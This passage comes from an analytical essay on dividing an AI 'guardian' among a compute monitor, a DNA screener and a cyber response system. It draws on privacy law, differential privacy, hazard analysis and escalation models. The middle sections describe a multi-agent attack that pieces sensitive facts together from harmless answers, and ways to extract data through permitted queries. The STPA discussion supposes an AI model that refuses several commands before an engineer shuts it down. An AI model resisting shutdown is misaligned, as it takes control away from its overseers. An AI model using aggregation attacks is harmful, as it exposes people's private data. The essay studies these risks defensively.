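| All three | It probably has an unannounced vaccine and a partner. | A named scientist is probably having treatment for cancer. |

Each system needs its own records. The response system, for example, would struggle to spot an intruder without knowing where laptops usually connect from. But a rival would pay for the inference about the vaccine, and an employer could misuse the inference about the scientist even if it were wrong and she was only visiting her father.

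Deleting the names would not help much. In 2000 the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney estimated from census data that 87% of Americans had a unique combination of five-digit postcode, birth date and sex. She had already used these details to find the medical records of William Weld, the governor of Massachusetts, in hospital data without names. Six people on the Cambridge voter list had his birth date, three of them were men, and he was the only one of the three who lived in his postcode. Philippe Golle repeated the estimate in 2006 and got lower figures of about 61% from the census Sweeney had used and 63% from the next one.

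A rough calculation shows why the estimates are high and why they can differ. Eighty years of birth dates and two sexes make about 58,400 combinations. If 10,000 people in one postcode were spread evenly over these, about 84% would have a combination to themselves. With 30,000 people, about 60% would. Organisations are easier to single out because there are fewer of them. Among 10,000 organisations, three independent facts that are each true of one in 50 would match an average of only 10,000/50³ = 0.08 others by chance.

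### The mosaic effect in court

American officials have long used the mosaic effect to justify secrecy. Agencies sometimes refuse requests for government records under the Freedom of Information Act because an enemy might combine a harmless-looking document with others. David Pozen, then a law student, examined this argument in the *Yale Law Journal* in 2005. He accepted that the effect was real. But in the WNYC Studios interview *Sum of Its Parts*, he objected that the argument could apply to almost any information and was nearly impossible to rebut, since it depends on what unknown adversaries might do in unknown ways. In the worst example he gave, the government closed a whole class of deportation hearings after the September 11 attacks instead of considering them one at a time.

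A guardian's owner could use the same argument to hide the monitor's error rate, or the number of networks the response system has isolated. Pozen knew of only one freedom-of-information case in which the argument had failed. In that case, the court ordered the government to release summary statistics that a reporter had requested on the FBI's use of search warrants that it did not immediately disclose to their targets. A guardian's overseers would need at least this kind of statistics.

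Courts later used the argument against the government. In 2010 a federal appeals court held in *United States v. Maynard* that tracking a car by GPS for nearly a month could reveal a full picture of the driver's life, as Just Security's *Bulk Data Collection and the Mosaic Theory* explains. The Supreme Court reviewed the case as *United States v. Jones* (2012). The majority relied on the physical attachment of the device to the car, but five justices, in two opinions, thought that long-term tracking itself intruded on a reasonable expectation of privacy. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Court held that obtaining seven days of a suspect's phone-location records was a search under the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches.

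In *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), the Supreme Court went further. Police investigating a bank robbery had Google supply anonymised location data for phones near the bank, then more data on fewer phones, and finally three names. The government argued that two hours of one man's movements revealed too little to count as a search. An appeals panel had agreed, reasoning in a passage quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy that a single trip does not show what a person does repeatedly. The Supreme Court disagreed, partly because the officers could choose their two hours from a database that recorded everything.

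Stevens & Lee's *Chatrie and the Future of Digital Privacy* suggests that the decision may in practice end the mosaic theory in Fourth Amendment law. If obtaining even two hours of location data is a search, judges no longer need to decide how much data adds up to one, at least for phone locations. But these cases are about how officials obtain data, and they do much less to settle whether agencies may combine records that each already holds lawfully.

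Germany's Federal Constitutional Court addressed that problem in February 2023. Hesse and Hamburg had passed laws allowing their police to run analysis software across databases collected for different purposes, and Hesse was already using a Palantir product. The court found both laws unconstitutional. It reasoned that linking the data intrudes on people's rights separately from the original collection, because it can produce new knowledge about them. Police need a stronger justification when they may link more kinds of data or use more open-ended methods. A serious intrusion is justified only by a sufficiently concrete danger to something as important as life or liberty. Legislators may set a lower threshold if they narrowly limit the data and the methods.

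This principle is sensible, but a guardian would find it hard to apply. In the earlier example, one sign raised the probability that an organisation was dangerous to only 0.05%, which is hardly a concrete danger. Officials would find the other two signs only by combining records. A short referral message would be more likely to meet a lower threshold than a search through everything the three systems hold.

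### How privacy losses add up

Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, puts a number on how much an output can reveal about one person. Let M be a program that computes something from a database, usually with some random noise added. M has a privacy loss of at most ε if, for any two databases D and D′ that differ in only one person's record, and any set S of possible outputs,

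P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S).

Suppose an observer knows everyone else's records and thinks it equally likely that a certain scientist did or did not order viral DNA. If the screener publishes a statistic with a privacy loss of 0.5, the statistic can change those odds by a factor of at most e^0.5 ≈ 1.65, so the observer's probability that the scientist ordered it can rise from 50% to at most about 62%.

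The basic composition rule is that privacy losses add. Ten such outputs have a total loss of up to 5, and since e^5 ≈ 148, they could raise the same probability from 50% to 99.3%. The rule also holds when the outputs come from different systems, if the person's data are in all of them. The 99.3% figure is a worst case, and ten statistics on unrelated subjects might reveal much less.

Dwork, Guy Rothblum and Salil Vadhan proved a bound in 2010 that is often tighter. For k outputs that each have a loss of ε, the total is at most

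ε√(2k ln(1/δ)) + kε(e^ε − 1),

if people accept a small probability, roughly δ, that the guarantee fails. The total can be lower than the sum because the noise makes some outputs point away from the truth, which partly cancels the others. With δ at one in a million, the two rules compare as follows.

| Outputs | Loss from each | Simple sum | Tighter bound | Largest shift in the odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
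| 10 | 0.5 | 5 | 11.6, so the simple sum is better | 148 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 5 | 2.9 | about 18 |
| 1,000 | 0.005 | 5 | 0.86 | about 2.4 |

The tighter bound is useful when there are many outputs with very small losses, such as daily statistics about thousands of laboratories, but it doesn't help when there are only ten outputs and each is fairly revealing.

Differential privacy also limits how informative an alarm can be. If each laboratory's record has a privacy loss of at most 0.5, an alarm about that laboratory can be at most 1.65 times as likely when its record shows a threat as when it does not. The weak signs in the earlier example had a likelihood ratio of 5, which requires a privacy loss of at least 1.6. Reaching the alarm threshold, a ratio of 100, requires at least 4.6. Differential privacy therefore suits totals, including the statistics that overseers need, but an alarm that names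 a laboratory cannot both be strong evidence and give that laboratory much privacy.

### Harmless answers from several agents

AI agents that answer questions one at a time can leak information in the same way. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal, 2025) describes 119 artificial scenarios in which different agents hold different data tables. In one example, an attacker gets customers' names from one agent, their purchases from a second and their insurance claims from a third. Together these suggest that one customer, who has no diagnosed heart condition, is monitoring himself for one. The paper also includes harmless tasks that require combining answers, so that an agent cannot do well by refusing everything.

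The first percentage in each cell is the share of attacks that failed completely, and the second is the share of harmless tasks that succeeded.

| How the agents decided whether to answer | Qwen3-32B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary step-by-step reasoning | 31% / 69% | 34% / 66% | 71% / 64% |
| Estimating what the questioner already knew and wanted | 89% / 57% | 97% / 53% | 94% / 62% |
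| Voting several times alone, with one refusal enough to block | 97% / 57% | 93% / 61% | 81% / 66% |
| Sharing their histories and voting together, with one refusal enough to block | 87% / 70% | 90% / 70% | 88% / 66% |

The attacker received a correct plan in every scenario, so these results are close to the worst case. In the last three rows, the agents also knew in advance which combinations were sensitive. Designers of a guardian would have to list those combinations themselves and would surely miss some.

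Patil and colleagues favour the shared defence because it blocks most attacks while refusing fewer harmless requests. But the shared histories include the agents' answers as well as the questions, so each agent learns part of what the others know. If the monitor, the screener and the response system used this defence, they would be pooling data to stop others from pooling it. The benefit is also small, since sharing beat the best defence without sharing only for Gemini, by about 3 points on the average of the two percentages.

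### Releasing only the answer

A better reply from defenders of the division is that systems can combine their data without letting anyone see it. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) describes systems that enforce preset rules about who may know what, when they may know it and what they may do with it. Drexler proposed the name "structured transparency" for this approach. For example, a bomb-sniffing dog can indicate that a bag is safe without revealing what is inside.

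Trask and colleagues divide the problem into five parts, which apply to the guardian roughly as follows:

- Input privacy means that the three systems can contribute records that nobody else can read.
- Output privacy means that whoever receives the answer cannot work backwards to those records.
- Input verification shows that the records came from real data centres, orders and networks.
- Output verification shows that the computer ran the approved question.
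- Flow governance gives everyone with a legitimate interest a guarantee that the data will serve only the agreed use.

Secure multi-party computation can provide much of the input privacy. Suppose each system holds a 1 if it has found a warning sign about a laboratory and a 0 otherwise. The monitor adds a secret random number, say 62, to its 1 and sends 63 to the screener. The screener adds its own 1 and sends 64 to the response system, which adds 0 and returns 64. The monitor then subtracts 62 and announces a total of 2. The screener and the response system see only numbers disguised by the random one. In real protocols, the sums wrap around at a fixed maximum, so their size reveals nothing about the inputs. More elaborate versions can report only whether the total has reached three.

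In a 2018 talk on surveillance, Ben Garfinkel described similar methods for police work. When someone robs several banks, the police may want to know whose phone was near all of them, and have sometimes collected tens of thousands of people's records to do so. Researchers showed in 2014 how to obtain only the names that appear in the records for every bank. Garfinkel also described a protocol, which he believed the Estonian government had used, for finding tax fraud by comparing companies' accounts without collecting them.

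In the earlier comparison of remedies, referral messages revealed the names of about 2,710 innocent organisations. A secure computation that raised an alarm after three reports would catch the same dangerous projects, but officials would learn the names of only the ten or so innocent organisations that set it off. When the question is fixed and the signs are known, this is clearly better than sending referrals.

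It is less helpful when the question is not fixed, and, like a referral, it would miss a front company such as Aum's. In *Security without Dystopia*, Drexler (2024) proposes a way around this problem. AI systems inside a secure boundary would have access to rich data and could follow any clue, but would report only specific signs of a threat. Human investigators could ask a limited number of questions about particular cases, and would receive more information if there were substantial evidence of a serious threat.

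The AI inside the boundary could probably connect a front company with its owner. But if one AI system reads the records of all three duties, the guardian's data are no longer divided. The boundary limits only what the system outputs, and anyone who breached the boundary could take all the records. So this design gives up more of the original proposal than secure computation does, in return for a better chance of detecting something unexpected.

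### Asking many approved questions

A limit on the number of questions may not stop an official from identifying a single laboratory. Suppose the official may ask 20 yes-or-no questions a month about groups of laboratories, and wants to know which one of 10,000 laboratories the monitor is investigating. The official can ask whether it is in the first half of the list, then keep halving the group that contains it. Fourteen questions are enough, since 2^14 = 16,384. Two totals can also reveal one person's figure if one total includes the whole staff and the other includes everybody except that person.

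Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved more generally in 2003 that anyone who receives sufficiently accurate answers to enough questions about a database can reconstruct nearly all of it. Filtering out suspicious questions helps, but refusals can also reveal information. If the screener refuses to answer only when it is investigating a company, anyone it refuses can infer that the company is under investigation.

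A privacy budget works better here than a question limit because it limits what the answers could reveal together. But everyone who can ask has to share the same budget. If the monitor, the screener and the response system each have a budget of 5, their total loss could reach 15, enough to shift the odds about one person by a factor of more than three million. The Supreme Court raised a similar problem in *Chatrie*. It asked whether officers who could take six hours of location data without a warrant could request another six half an hour later, and whether federal and state investigators could each have their own allowance.

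Somebody therefore has to keep a single record of what all three systems have released. The record keeper would be a kind of coordinator, but a fairly safe one if it can see only each question's type and privacy loss, and can refuse a release but not order one. Alarms that name a laboratory would need a separate limit, such as a maximum number of names per month, because a strict privacy budget would make them useless. With both limits, structured transparency could still work over a large number of routine questions, though the guardian would sometimes have to stop answering.

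### An owner who can change the questions

An owner who is allowed to rewrite the approved questions is a more serious problem. Suppose the systems may answer "Which organisations show all three signs?" and a new minister changes this to "Which organisations show any of them and employ a known protester?" The encryption would still work, an auditor could confirm that the computer had run the approved question, and nobody would see any record except the answer. But the mandate would have expanded greatly with little extra work, because the systems were already connected.

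Trask and colleagues acknowledge this. They describe the tools as morally agnostic and think people should always ask whom an information flow is ideal for. Secure computation can require every data holder to agree before it runs, and *Security without Dystopia* suggests permissions that need several keys. If a court, an association of laboratories and the legislature each held a key, the minister could not change the question alone, but the keys would add little protection if three agencies under the minister held them.

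Google's procedure in *Chatrie* shows how a limited release can go wrong even when no one asks a new question. Officers and Google narrowed the list of phones between them. NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) reports that Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson thought this violated the Fourth Amendment, because no judge supervised the later steps and the procedure left too much to their discretion. The full Court did not decide whether the warrant made the search lawful. For a guardian, it would be safer if someone outside the owning agency approved each step from an anonymous warning to identifying a person.

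Google later adopted a stronger limit. In July 2025 it began keeping location histories on users' devices instead of its servers, and it says it can no longer answer warrants of this kind. Changing the approved questions would not give a minister access to data Google no longer holds, although Google could rebuild the database.

A guardian's systems need some records, so they cannot rely on this completely, but they could delete records sooner. If they don't, officials could use a newly approved question to search old records. The new American rules require DNA suppliers to keep records for at least eight years, so a question approved in 2035 could cover orders from 2027. Deleting most records after 90 days would prevent that, but it would also erase signs of slow preparations. Aum's guilty pleas in Australia, for example, came 18 months before the attack on the Tokyo subway. A reasonable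 compromise would be to keep older records encrypted, with a court and a body independent of the government each holding one of the keys.

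## Accidents among systems that each work as specified

Giving keys to several institutions can stop a minister from misusing the guardian's records, but it does not prevent accidents. The biotechnology firm in the earlier example lost its network for a week even though the monitor, the screener and the response system all followed their instructions. Safety engineers have long studied accidents like this in aircraft and spacecraft, and their methods could help designers foresee some of them before connecting the systems.

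### Safety as a problem of control

Nancy Leveson, the engineer who tested N-version programming with Knight, argues that safety is a property of a whole system, not of its parts. One example in Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018) concerns rental cars in Washington state. A local company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved while its engine was off. Although the devices and the ferries both worked as their makers intended, the ferries' movement triggered the devices when the cars were on board, and the ferries came to a standstill until tow trucks could remove the cars.

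Engineers traditionally examine each part of a system separately and then combine the results. Leveson and Thomas give four conditions under which this works:

- each part operates independently;
- each part behaves the same way in the whole as it does alone;
- the parts have no feedback loops or other indirect interactions;
- engineers can examine the interactions two at a time and combine the results.

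A guardian breaks the first condition as soon as the response system can disconnect a network that the monitor or the screener uses.

Leveson's alternative is an accident model called STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which treats safety as a problem of control. A controller, which may be a person, a program or an institution, acts on a process, receives feedback, and chooses its next action using a model of the process's state. Thomas (2013) points out that accidents often occur when this process model is wrong. On the Mars Polar Lander, for example, unfolding the legs produced false signals of a landing. Engineers expected this noise, but nobody had mentioned it in the software's requirements, so the software shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface.

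Leveson's *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* discusses further dangers of having several controllers. Two controllers may each leave a case to the other if it falls where their responsibilities meet, or give conflicting orders if their responsibilities overlap.

### A conflict over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a Boeing cargo plane collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people aboard. One air traffic controller in Zurich was responsible for both aircraft. Both carried TCAS, an automatic system that detects nearby aircraft and, if a collision is likely, advises one crew to climb and the other to descend. The German accident investigators, the BFU, reconstructed the last minute before the collision in *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004).

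| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns both crews of nearby traffic. |
| 43 | The controller orders the Tupolev to descend. |
| 36 | TCAS advises the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. Both aircraft descend. |
| 29 | The controller repeats his order to the Tupolev. |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew report their descent by radio, but the controller does not hear them. |
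| 8 | TCAS advises the Tupolev to climb faster. |

The BFU found no evidence that TCAS had malfunctioned in either aircraft. It concluded that the controller's order would still have prevented the collision if TCAS had not reacted. The aircraft would probably also have missed each other if both crews had followed TCAS. But the Tupolev's crew obeyed the controller and the Boeing's crew obeyed TCAS.

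The important boundary was the handover of authority over an aircraft's height from the controller to TCAS. The BFU, quoted by FlightGlobal, explains that the designers of TCAS intended crews to follow its advice even against a controller's orders. But the Tupolev's operations manual gave the controller the highest priority, and the international rules were incomplete and partly contradictory. The controller also couldn't see what TCAS had advised. He saw the Tupolev start to descend, believed he had solved the problem, and turned to another aircraft.

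Überlingen is an imperfect example of an accident without failures. The controller noticed the danger late. Maintenance work had disabled a visual alarm that would have warned him roughly two and a half minutes before the collision. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the danger but could not get through by phone, and the second Zurich controller was resting. These failures explain why the aircraft came so close, but not why two protections that would each probably have prevented the collision alone cancelled each other out.

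### A gap over Iraq

On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. The fighters were enforcing a no-fly zone meant to protect the Kurds. An AWACS radar aircraft directed the flights. One controller aboard handled aircraft on their way to and from the zone, and another handled those inside.

The helicopters had entered the zone but were still using the first controller's radio frequency, so they could not hear the fighters, which were using the second controller's. The Army crews did not know that a different identification code applied inside the zone, so their transponders were sending the code for flights outside it. When the fighters checked the code electronically, they did not get the right reply.

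The fighter pilots flew past for a closer look, and the leader mistook the Black Hawks for Iraqi helicopters. The second pilot had to confirm the identification independently. *Redundancy as a Design Principle and an Operating Principle* (Carroll, 2004) reports that the second pilot couldn't get a clear view and said only that he saw two helicopters. Each pilot then assumed that the other had identified the helicopters correctly.

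The critical boundary was the edge of the zone, where one controller should have handed responsibility for the helicopters to the other. Leveson uses the shootdown as an extended example of STAMP in *Engineering a Safer World*. The pilots and the AWACS crew made serious mistakes, so the shootdown is weaker evidence than the ferry case that accidents can happen when every part works. But even with better training in recognising helicopters, the Army and the Air Force would still have used different codes and frequencies in the same airspace.

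### A hazard analysis of the three systems

STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) is a method for finding such problems in advance. Analysts first name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards, which are states of the whole system that could lead to those losses. They then draw a control structure showing who controls what, look for control actions that could cause a hazard, and work out why a controller might take them.

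The method works for any loss that the people concerned find unacceptable, so an analysis of the guardian can include mandate expansion. Three losses are enough for a short version:

1. People die in a pandemic or an attack.
2. People suffer because the guardian has cut off a service they need.
3. The guardian does something that nobody authorised.

The hazards include a dangerous DNA order shipping without an adequate check, which could lead to the first loss. Another hazard is disconnecting a facility that people's safety depends on, which could lead to the first or second loss. Permitted actions could also combine to produce an effect that nobody approved, which could lead to the second or third loss.

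In the control structure, the legislature sets the mandates of three agencies, each of which controls one system. The monitor and the screener send alerts to the response system, but it sends nothing back. A weakness is already visible in the drawing, since the monitor and the screener cannot find out what the response system is about to do.

Thomas lists four ways a control action can be hazardous. The controller may fail to give a necessary command, give a harmful one, give a command too early or too late, or stop it too soon or continue it too long.

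| Control action | Not given | Given when harmful | Wrong time | Wrong duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The monitor reports a data centre | A dangerous project goes unreported because its model has a licence. | A report on a vaccine maker leads to its isolation. | The report arrives after the DNA has shipped. | Reports stop while the project continues. |
| The screener holds an order | A dangerous order ships because the customer is trusted. | A vaccine maker cannot get DNA during an outbreak. | The hold arrives after the DNA has shipped. | The hold expires before an official reviews it. |
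| The response system isolates a network | An attack spreads. | The screener loses the data centre it runs on. | The attacker has already moved elsewhere. | The network reconnects while the attacker is still in it. |

The trusted customer is an example of a gap. Suppose an intruder steals a vaccine laboratory's password and orders parts of a virus that the laboratory often buys. The screener recognises the virus but releases the order, because the laboratory is an approved customer and stolen passwords fall under the response system's mandate. The response system detects a login from an unfamiliar computer but does nothing, because it may act only on attacks that damage networks, and DNA orders fall under the screener's mandate. The monitor finds no unlicensed training. The intruder gets the DNA even though all three systems have met their specifications.

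The cause is an error in the screener's process model, which treats an approved account as the approved customer. Either agency could close the gap by widening its own system's mandate, so that the screener reads everyone's login records or the response system reads everyone's DNA orders. It would be better to constrain the whole system, so that no supplier may ship a listed sequence until a named system has confirmed who placed the order. The screener could then send the response system only the account and the time of the order, and receive a yes or no about whether the login looked suspicious. This would still slightly expand what both systems do, so somebody would have to authorise it.

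A conflict arises, for example, if malicious software is spreading in the screener's data centre and the response system isolates the building for its maximum of six hours. Suppliers send the screener 1,200 orders an hour, and may ship any order that has waited an hour without an answer. The 6,000 orders that arrive in the first five hours therefore ship unchecked. An attacker who knew this could infect the data centre just to stop the screening.

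A longer waiting time would delay vaccine makers, and forbidding the response system to touch the building would give attackers a safe place to work. The designers need two constraints that fit together. First, suppliers may not ship while the screener is offline. Second, before isolating the building, the response system must start a backup of the screener elsewhere and wait up to ten minutes for it. The second constraint also requires the screener's agency to maintain a backup.

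### Who can impose a rule on all of them

None of the three agencies could impose these constraints alone. The screener's agency, for example, cannot tell another agency how to isolate a building. Aviation had the same problem after Überlingen, because airlines and controllers from many countries had to follow one rule. The BFU could only make recommendations. It recommended that the International Civil Aviation Organization, a United Nations agency, require pilots to follow TCAS even when a controller orders something else, and that TCAS advice be sent automatically to controllers.

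The legislature could impose rules on the guardian, but it could not examine every software update for new conflicts. A small safety board could do this if it had access to all three specifications and the power to reject changes that broke a constraint. It would not need access to the systems' records or the power to operate them. The narrow proposal allows such a board because it forbids giving the general task of preventing catastrophe to an AI system, but not to a human institution.

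The board would be a weaker coordinator than the one Ngo described, but it could still gain influence by approving an urgent update only if an agency accepted an unrelated condition. The legislature could reduce this risk by publishing the constraints and requiring the board to say which constraint each rejected change would break.

### What analysts have found in AI systems

Researchers have begun to apply STPA to AI systems. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) applied it to a scenario from Korbak and colleagues about keeping an AI system under control. He derived a list of unsafe control actions and found that the method can identify causes that a less structured analysis may miss. He suggests using it alongside capability tests and emergency procedures.

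*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) analyses a company's engineers, its safety staff and its AI model as controllers. One control action is an engineer's command to shut down a running copy of the model. The engineer might fail to give the command when the model has stopped responding, or might give it while the model is working normally. The engineer might also give it too late, after the model has refused several commands, or too early, before it is clear that anything is wrong. An official deciding whether to shut down a guardian's response system would face the same timing problem.

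Some developers use language models to carry out the analysis. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to one such tool and finds hazards in the software around the model. For instance, the tool might fail to log a call to the model, or email a report that still contains unresolved errors. Somebody could also manipulate the result by tampering with the description of the system under analysis. A safety board that relied on such a tool would have to include the tool in its own analysis.

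Leveson and Thomas, who developed STPA, report that in every comparison with older methods it found all the causes those methods found and many more. That is a strong claim, and *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026) describes scientific evaluations of the new tools as only beginning. The AI studies are useful evidence that the method finds plausible hazards. But a list of hazards does not give their probabilities, and an analyst can include only the interactions shown in the diagram.

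### When more guards make a site less safe

A simpler response to a gap is to add another system to cover it. The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that extra protection can backfire. At the time, American officials were adding guards at nuclear sites in response to the September 11 attacks.

First, an added component can disable the others. In a passage quoted in Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)*, Sagan supposes that 40% of engine failures on an aircraft also destroy its other engines, for example by starting a fire. If each engine fails on 1% of flights, far more often than a real engine does, and the aircraft can fly on one, it crashes on 1% of flights with one engine, about 0.8% with two and about 1.2% with three. In a guardian, each added system that can isolate networks could likewise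 disconnect the others by mistake.

Second, guards may make less effort because they expect others to do the work. In Sagan's illustration, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004), a reply to Sagan, shows that the force as a whole performs very differently if each additional guard instead multiplies everyone's effectiveness by 0.85 or 0.95.

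| Number of guards | Sagan's assumption | Multiply by 0.85 | Multiply by 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Bunn notes that nobody has published data showing which curve is right. He finds the total collapse at six guards in Sagan's curve implausible, since many sites employ far more, and points out that with a larger force, a site can require two people to be present for every dangerous task. He suggests measuring the effect in exercises with mock attackers.

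The owners of an AI screener might become less careful because a response system exists, even though the screener itself will not. After complaints from laboratories, they could set the screener to hold fewer orders on the grounds that the response system will stop any attack. If the response system's owners reason the same way about the screener, the gap between what the two systems cover will widen further.

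Sagan's third argument is that people take more risks when they feel protected. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, managers at the company that made its booster rockets dropped their objections to the launch after an official reminded them of a backup seal, but the cold weather had weakened both seals. Others attribute the launch mainly to political pressure or NASA's rules for judging risks, so the example is open to dispute. With a guardian, officials might allow riskier virus research because three systems were watching for trouble.

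Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a simple security system and found support for Sagan's first two arguments but not the third. Yellman (2006), in *Redundancy in Designs*, complained that an earlier article in the same journal had overemphasised the pitfalls of redundancy. On this evidence, adding another system to the guardian could help or harm, and the designers would need to test the guardian with the new system included before relying on it.

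### What separation protects

Separation also prevents some accidents. If a faulty update crashes the screener, the monitor and the response system can keep working. In a single guardian, the same fault might stop all three functions, much as the CrowdStrike update crashed whole computers. This protection is weaker if the three systems share a foundation model.

Separate systems can also be much easier to test. Suppose each of the three systems has 100 relevant states. Testing every state of each system alone takes 300 tests, but testing every combination of states takes 100³, or one million. If the other systems can affect each system only through one incoming message with four possible values, then 3 × 100 × 4 = 1,200 tests cover every state with every message. These tests are enough only if the systems have no other connection. If they share a data centre that the drawing omits, they can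 pass all 1,200 tests and still fail together.

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a way to obtain some of these benefits. The method would use STPA to find hazards in task-specific agents, then enforce rules about which data may pass between their tools. In the guardian, such rules could keep the screener's customer records from reaching the monitor, but they would not stop the response system from disconnecting the screener's building, because that accident does not depend on data passing between the two systems.

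A single guardian would be prone to these problems too. Its modules could each leave a case to another or give conflicting commands. After an accident, its owner would have the advantage of being able to change them all without negotiating with other agencies. But outsiders would find conflicts between its modules harder to detect than conflicts between agencies with separate specifications and records.

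Separation is likely to reduce accidents when Leveson and Thomas's four conditions roughly hold. The DNA screener could come close to meeting them if it had its own computers, exchanged only a few fixed messages with the other systems, and held orders whenever it could not check them. Faults inside the systems would then probably be more dangerous than interactions between them.

Interactions become the bigger danger when the systems share facilities, control the same thing or depend on one another's timing. The response system does all three if it can isolate any network. Three systems form only three pairs to check for interactions, but the ten-system design described earlier forms 45 pairs and 120 groups of three. Adding critics and an auditor to make collusion harder therefore makes a hazard analysis much longer. The condition about feedback is probably the hardest to meet, because a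 response system may react to events that other automated defences have caused.

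## Escalation among automated defences

Two automated defences can push each other into extreme responses even if each reacts only in proportion to what it detects. Suppose the response system finds suspicious activity, scans thousands of networks and starts backup servers in several data centres. The compute monitor detects a surge in computing that could be an unlicensed training run, and sends the data centres far more queries than usual. An attacker looking for a way in might also send many queries, so the response system scans more networks and starts more servers. Even if the original suspicion was mistaken, each system now has real evidence of unusual activity.

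### Richardson's equations

The British physicist Lewis Fry Richardson began to describe the causes of war mathematically while serving in an ambulance unit in the First World War. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, gives his equations for an arms race between two countries:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

The variables x and y can stand for the alert levels of two automated defences, and the left-hand sides are the rates at which those levels change. The reaction terms, k and l, set how strongly each system responds to the other. The damping terms, a and b, pull a system's level back down as it takes up more computing time and staff and causes more complaints. The baseline pressures, g and h, come from ordinary suspicious events and would exist even if the other system did nothing.

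The two levels settle if the product of the damping terms exceeds the product of the reaction terms (ab > kl). If damping and baseline pressure are both 1 for each system, each settles at a level of 1 without any reaction. With a reaction of 0.8, both settle at 5, the solution of 0.8x − x + 1 = 0. With a reaction of 1.1, the product of the reaction terms is 1.21, which exceeds 1, and both levels grow without limit.

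| Time since both started at zero | Level with a reaction of 0.8 | Level with a reaction of 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.3 | 17 |
| 20 | 4.9 | 64 |
| 30 | 5.0 | 191 |

Near the limit, small changes in reaction have a large effect on the settled level. Raising the reaction to 0.9 doubles the level to 10, and raising it to 0.95 doubles it again to 20. An update that made both systems slightly more sensitive could therefore double their activity even if the outside threat had not changed. But a less reactive system can offset a more reactive one. If the monitor's reaction is 1.1 and the response system's is 0.8, the product is 0.88, and they settle at 17.5 and 15.

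Adding systems makes stability harder to achieve. Smith notes that three countries can be unstable together even if every pair would be stable. If the monitor, the screener and the response system all react to one another with a strength of 0.8, each has a total reaction of 1.6, which exceeds the damping of 1. Ten systems that all reacted equally to one another would have to keep each reaction below one ninth to remain stable.

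Real defences eventually stop growing because they run out of computers or reach the limits of their mandates. If the response system is allowed to isolate a network for at most six hours, escalation stops at that limit, though perhaps with most networks isolated. But each agency could then show the legislature a long record of genuine alarms when asking for wider powers.

The model has only modest support as a description of countries. Richardson said that the equations described "what people would do if they did not stop to think". He pointed to the exponential growth in the two alliances' military spending before the First World War, but pressures inside each country could have produced the same growth. Smith reports that most surveys find limited evidence of stable equations of this kind. India and Pakistan seemed to fit the model for several decades, but the relationship broke down after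 1997.

That may make them a better description of software with fixed rules than of governments. Designers can also measure software's reactions directly. In a test, they could hold the response system one step above its normal alert level and record how many steps the monitor's level rises, then hold the monitor one step up and record the response system's rise. If the product of the two rises is less than 1, the alert levels should settle, at least near the levels tested.

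### The Flash Crash

On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large American companies' shares, fell nearly 1,000 points within minutes and then recovered, according to FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe*. Staff of two American regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, traced the crash to one large sale. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* reports that a trader used a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 share index. The program set its selling rate at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price.

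High-frequency trading firms bought many of these contracts and quickly resold them, often to one another. In one 14-second period, according to the regulators' final report, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. This trading raised the volume, so the selling program sold faster. Other firms paused their own programs because prices were moving strangely. This was a sensible precaution for each firm, but together the pauses made the crash worse. Finextra's *Flash in the pan?* describes how they drained the market of liquidity, the capacity to absorb trades without large changes in price.

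The regulators concluded, in a passage reprinted by Misunderstood Finance (2010), that interacting programs can quickly erode liquidity, and that high trading volume does not reliably indicate liquidity. This is good evidence that automated systems can amplify one another's actions faster than people can intervene, but weaker evidence about defences, since the selling program did not treat other traders as a threat. The 2010 account was also incomplete. American prosecutors later charged a British trader, Navinder Sarao, with manipulating the E-mini market that day, and he pleaded guilty in 2016 to fraud and to placing orders he meant to cancel.

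### False warnings of nuclear war

On 9 November 1979 a simulated Soviet missile attack appeared on the live displays of NORAD, the American and Canadian air-defence command. Ten fighters took off, and the president's emergency command aircraft took off without him. The simulation was part of a computer test, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), which corrects the common story that somebody had loaded the wrong tape. NORAD never found out exactly how the simulation had reached the live displays.

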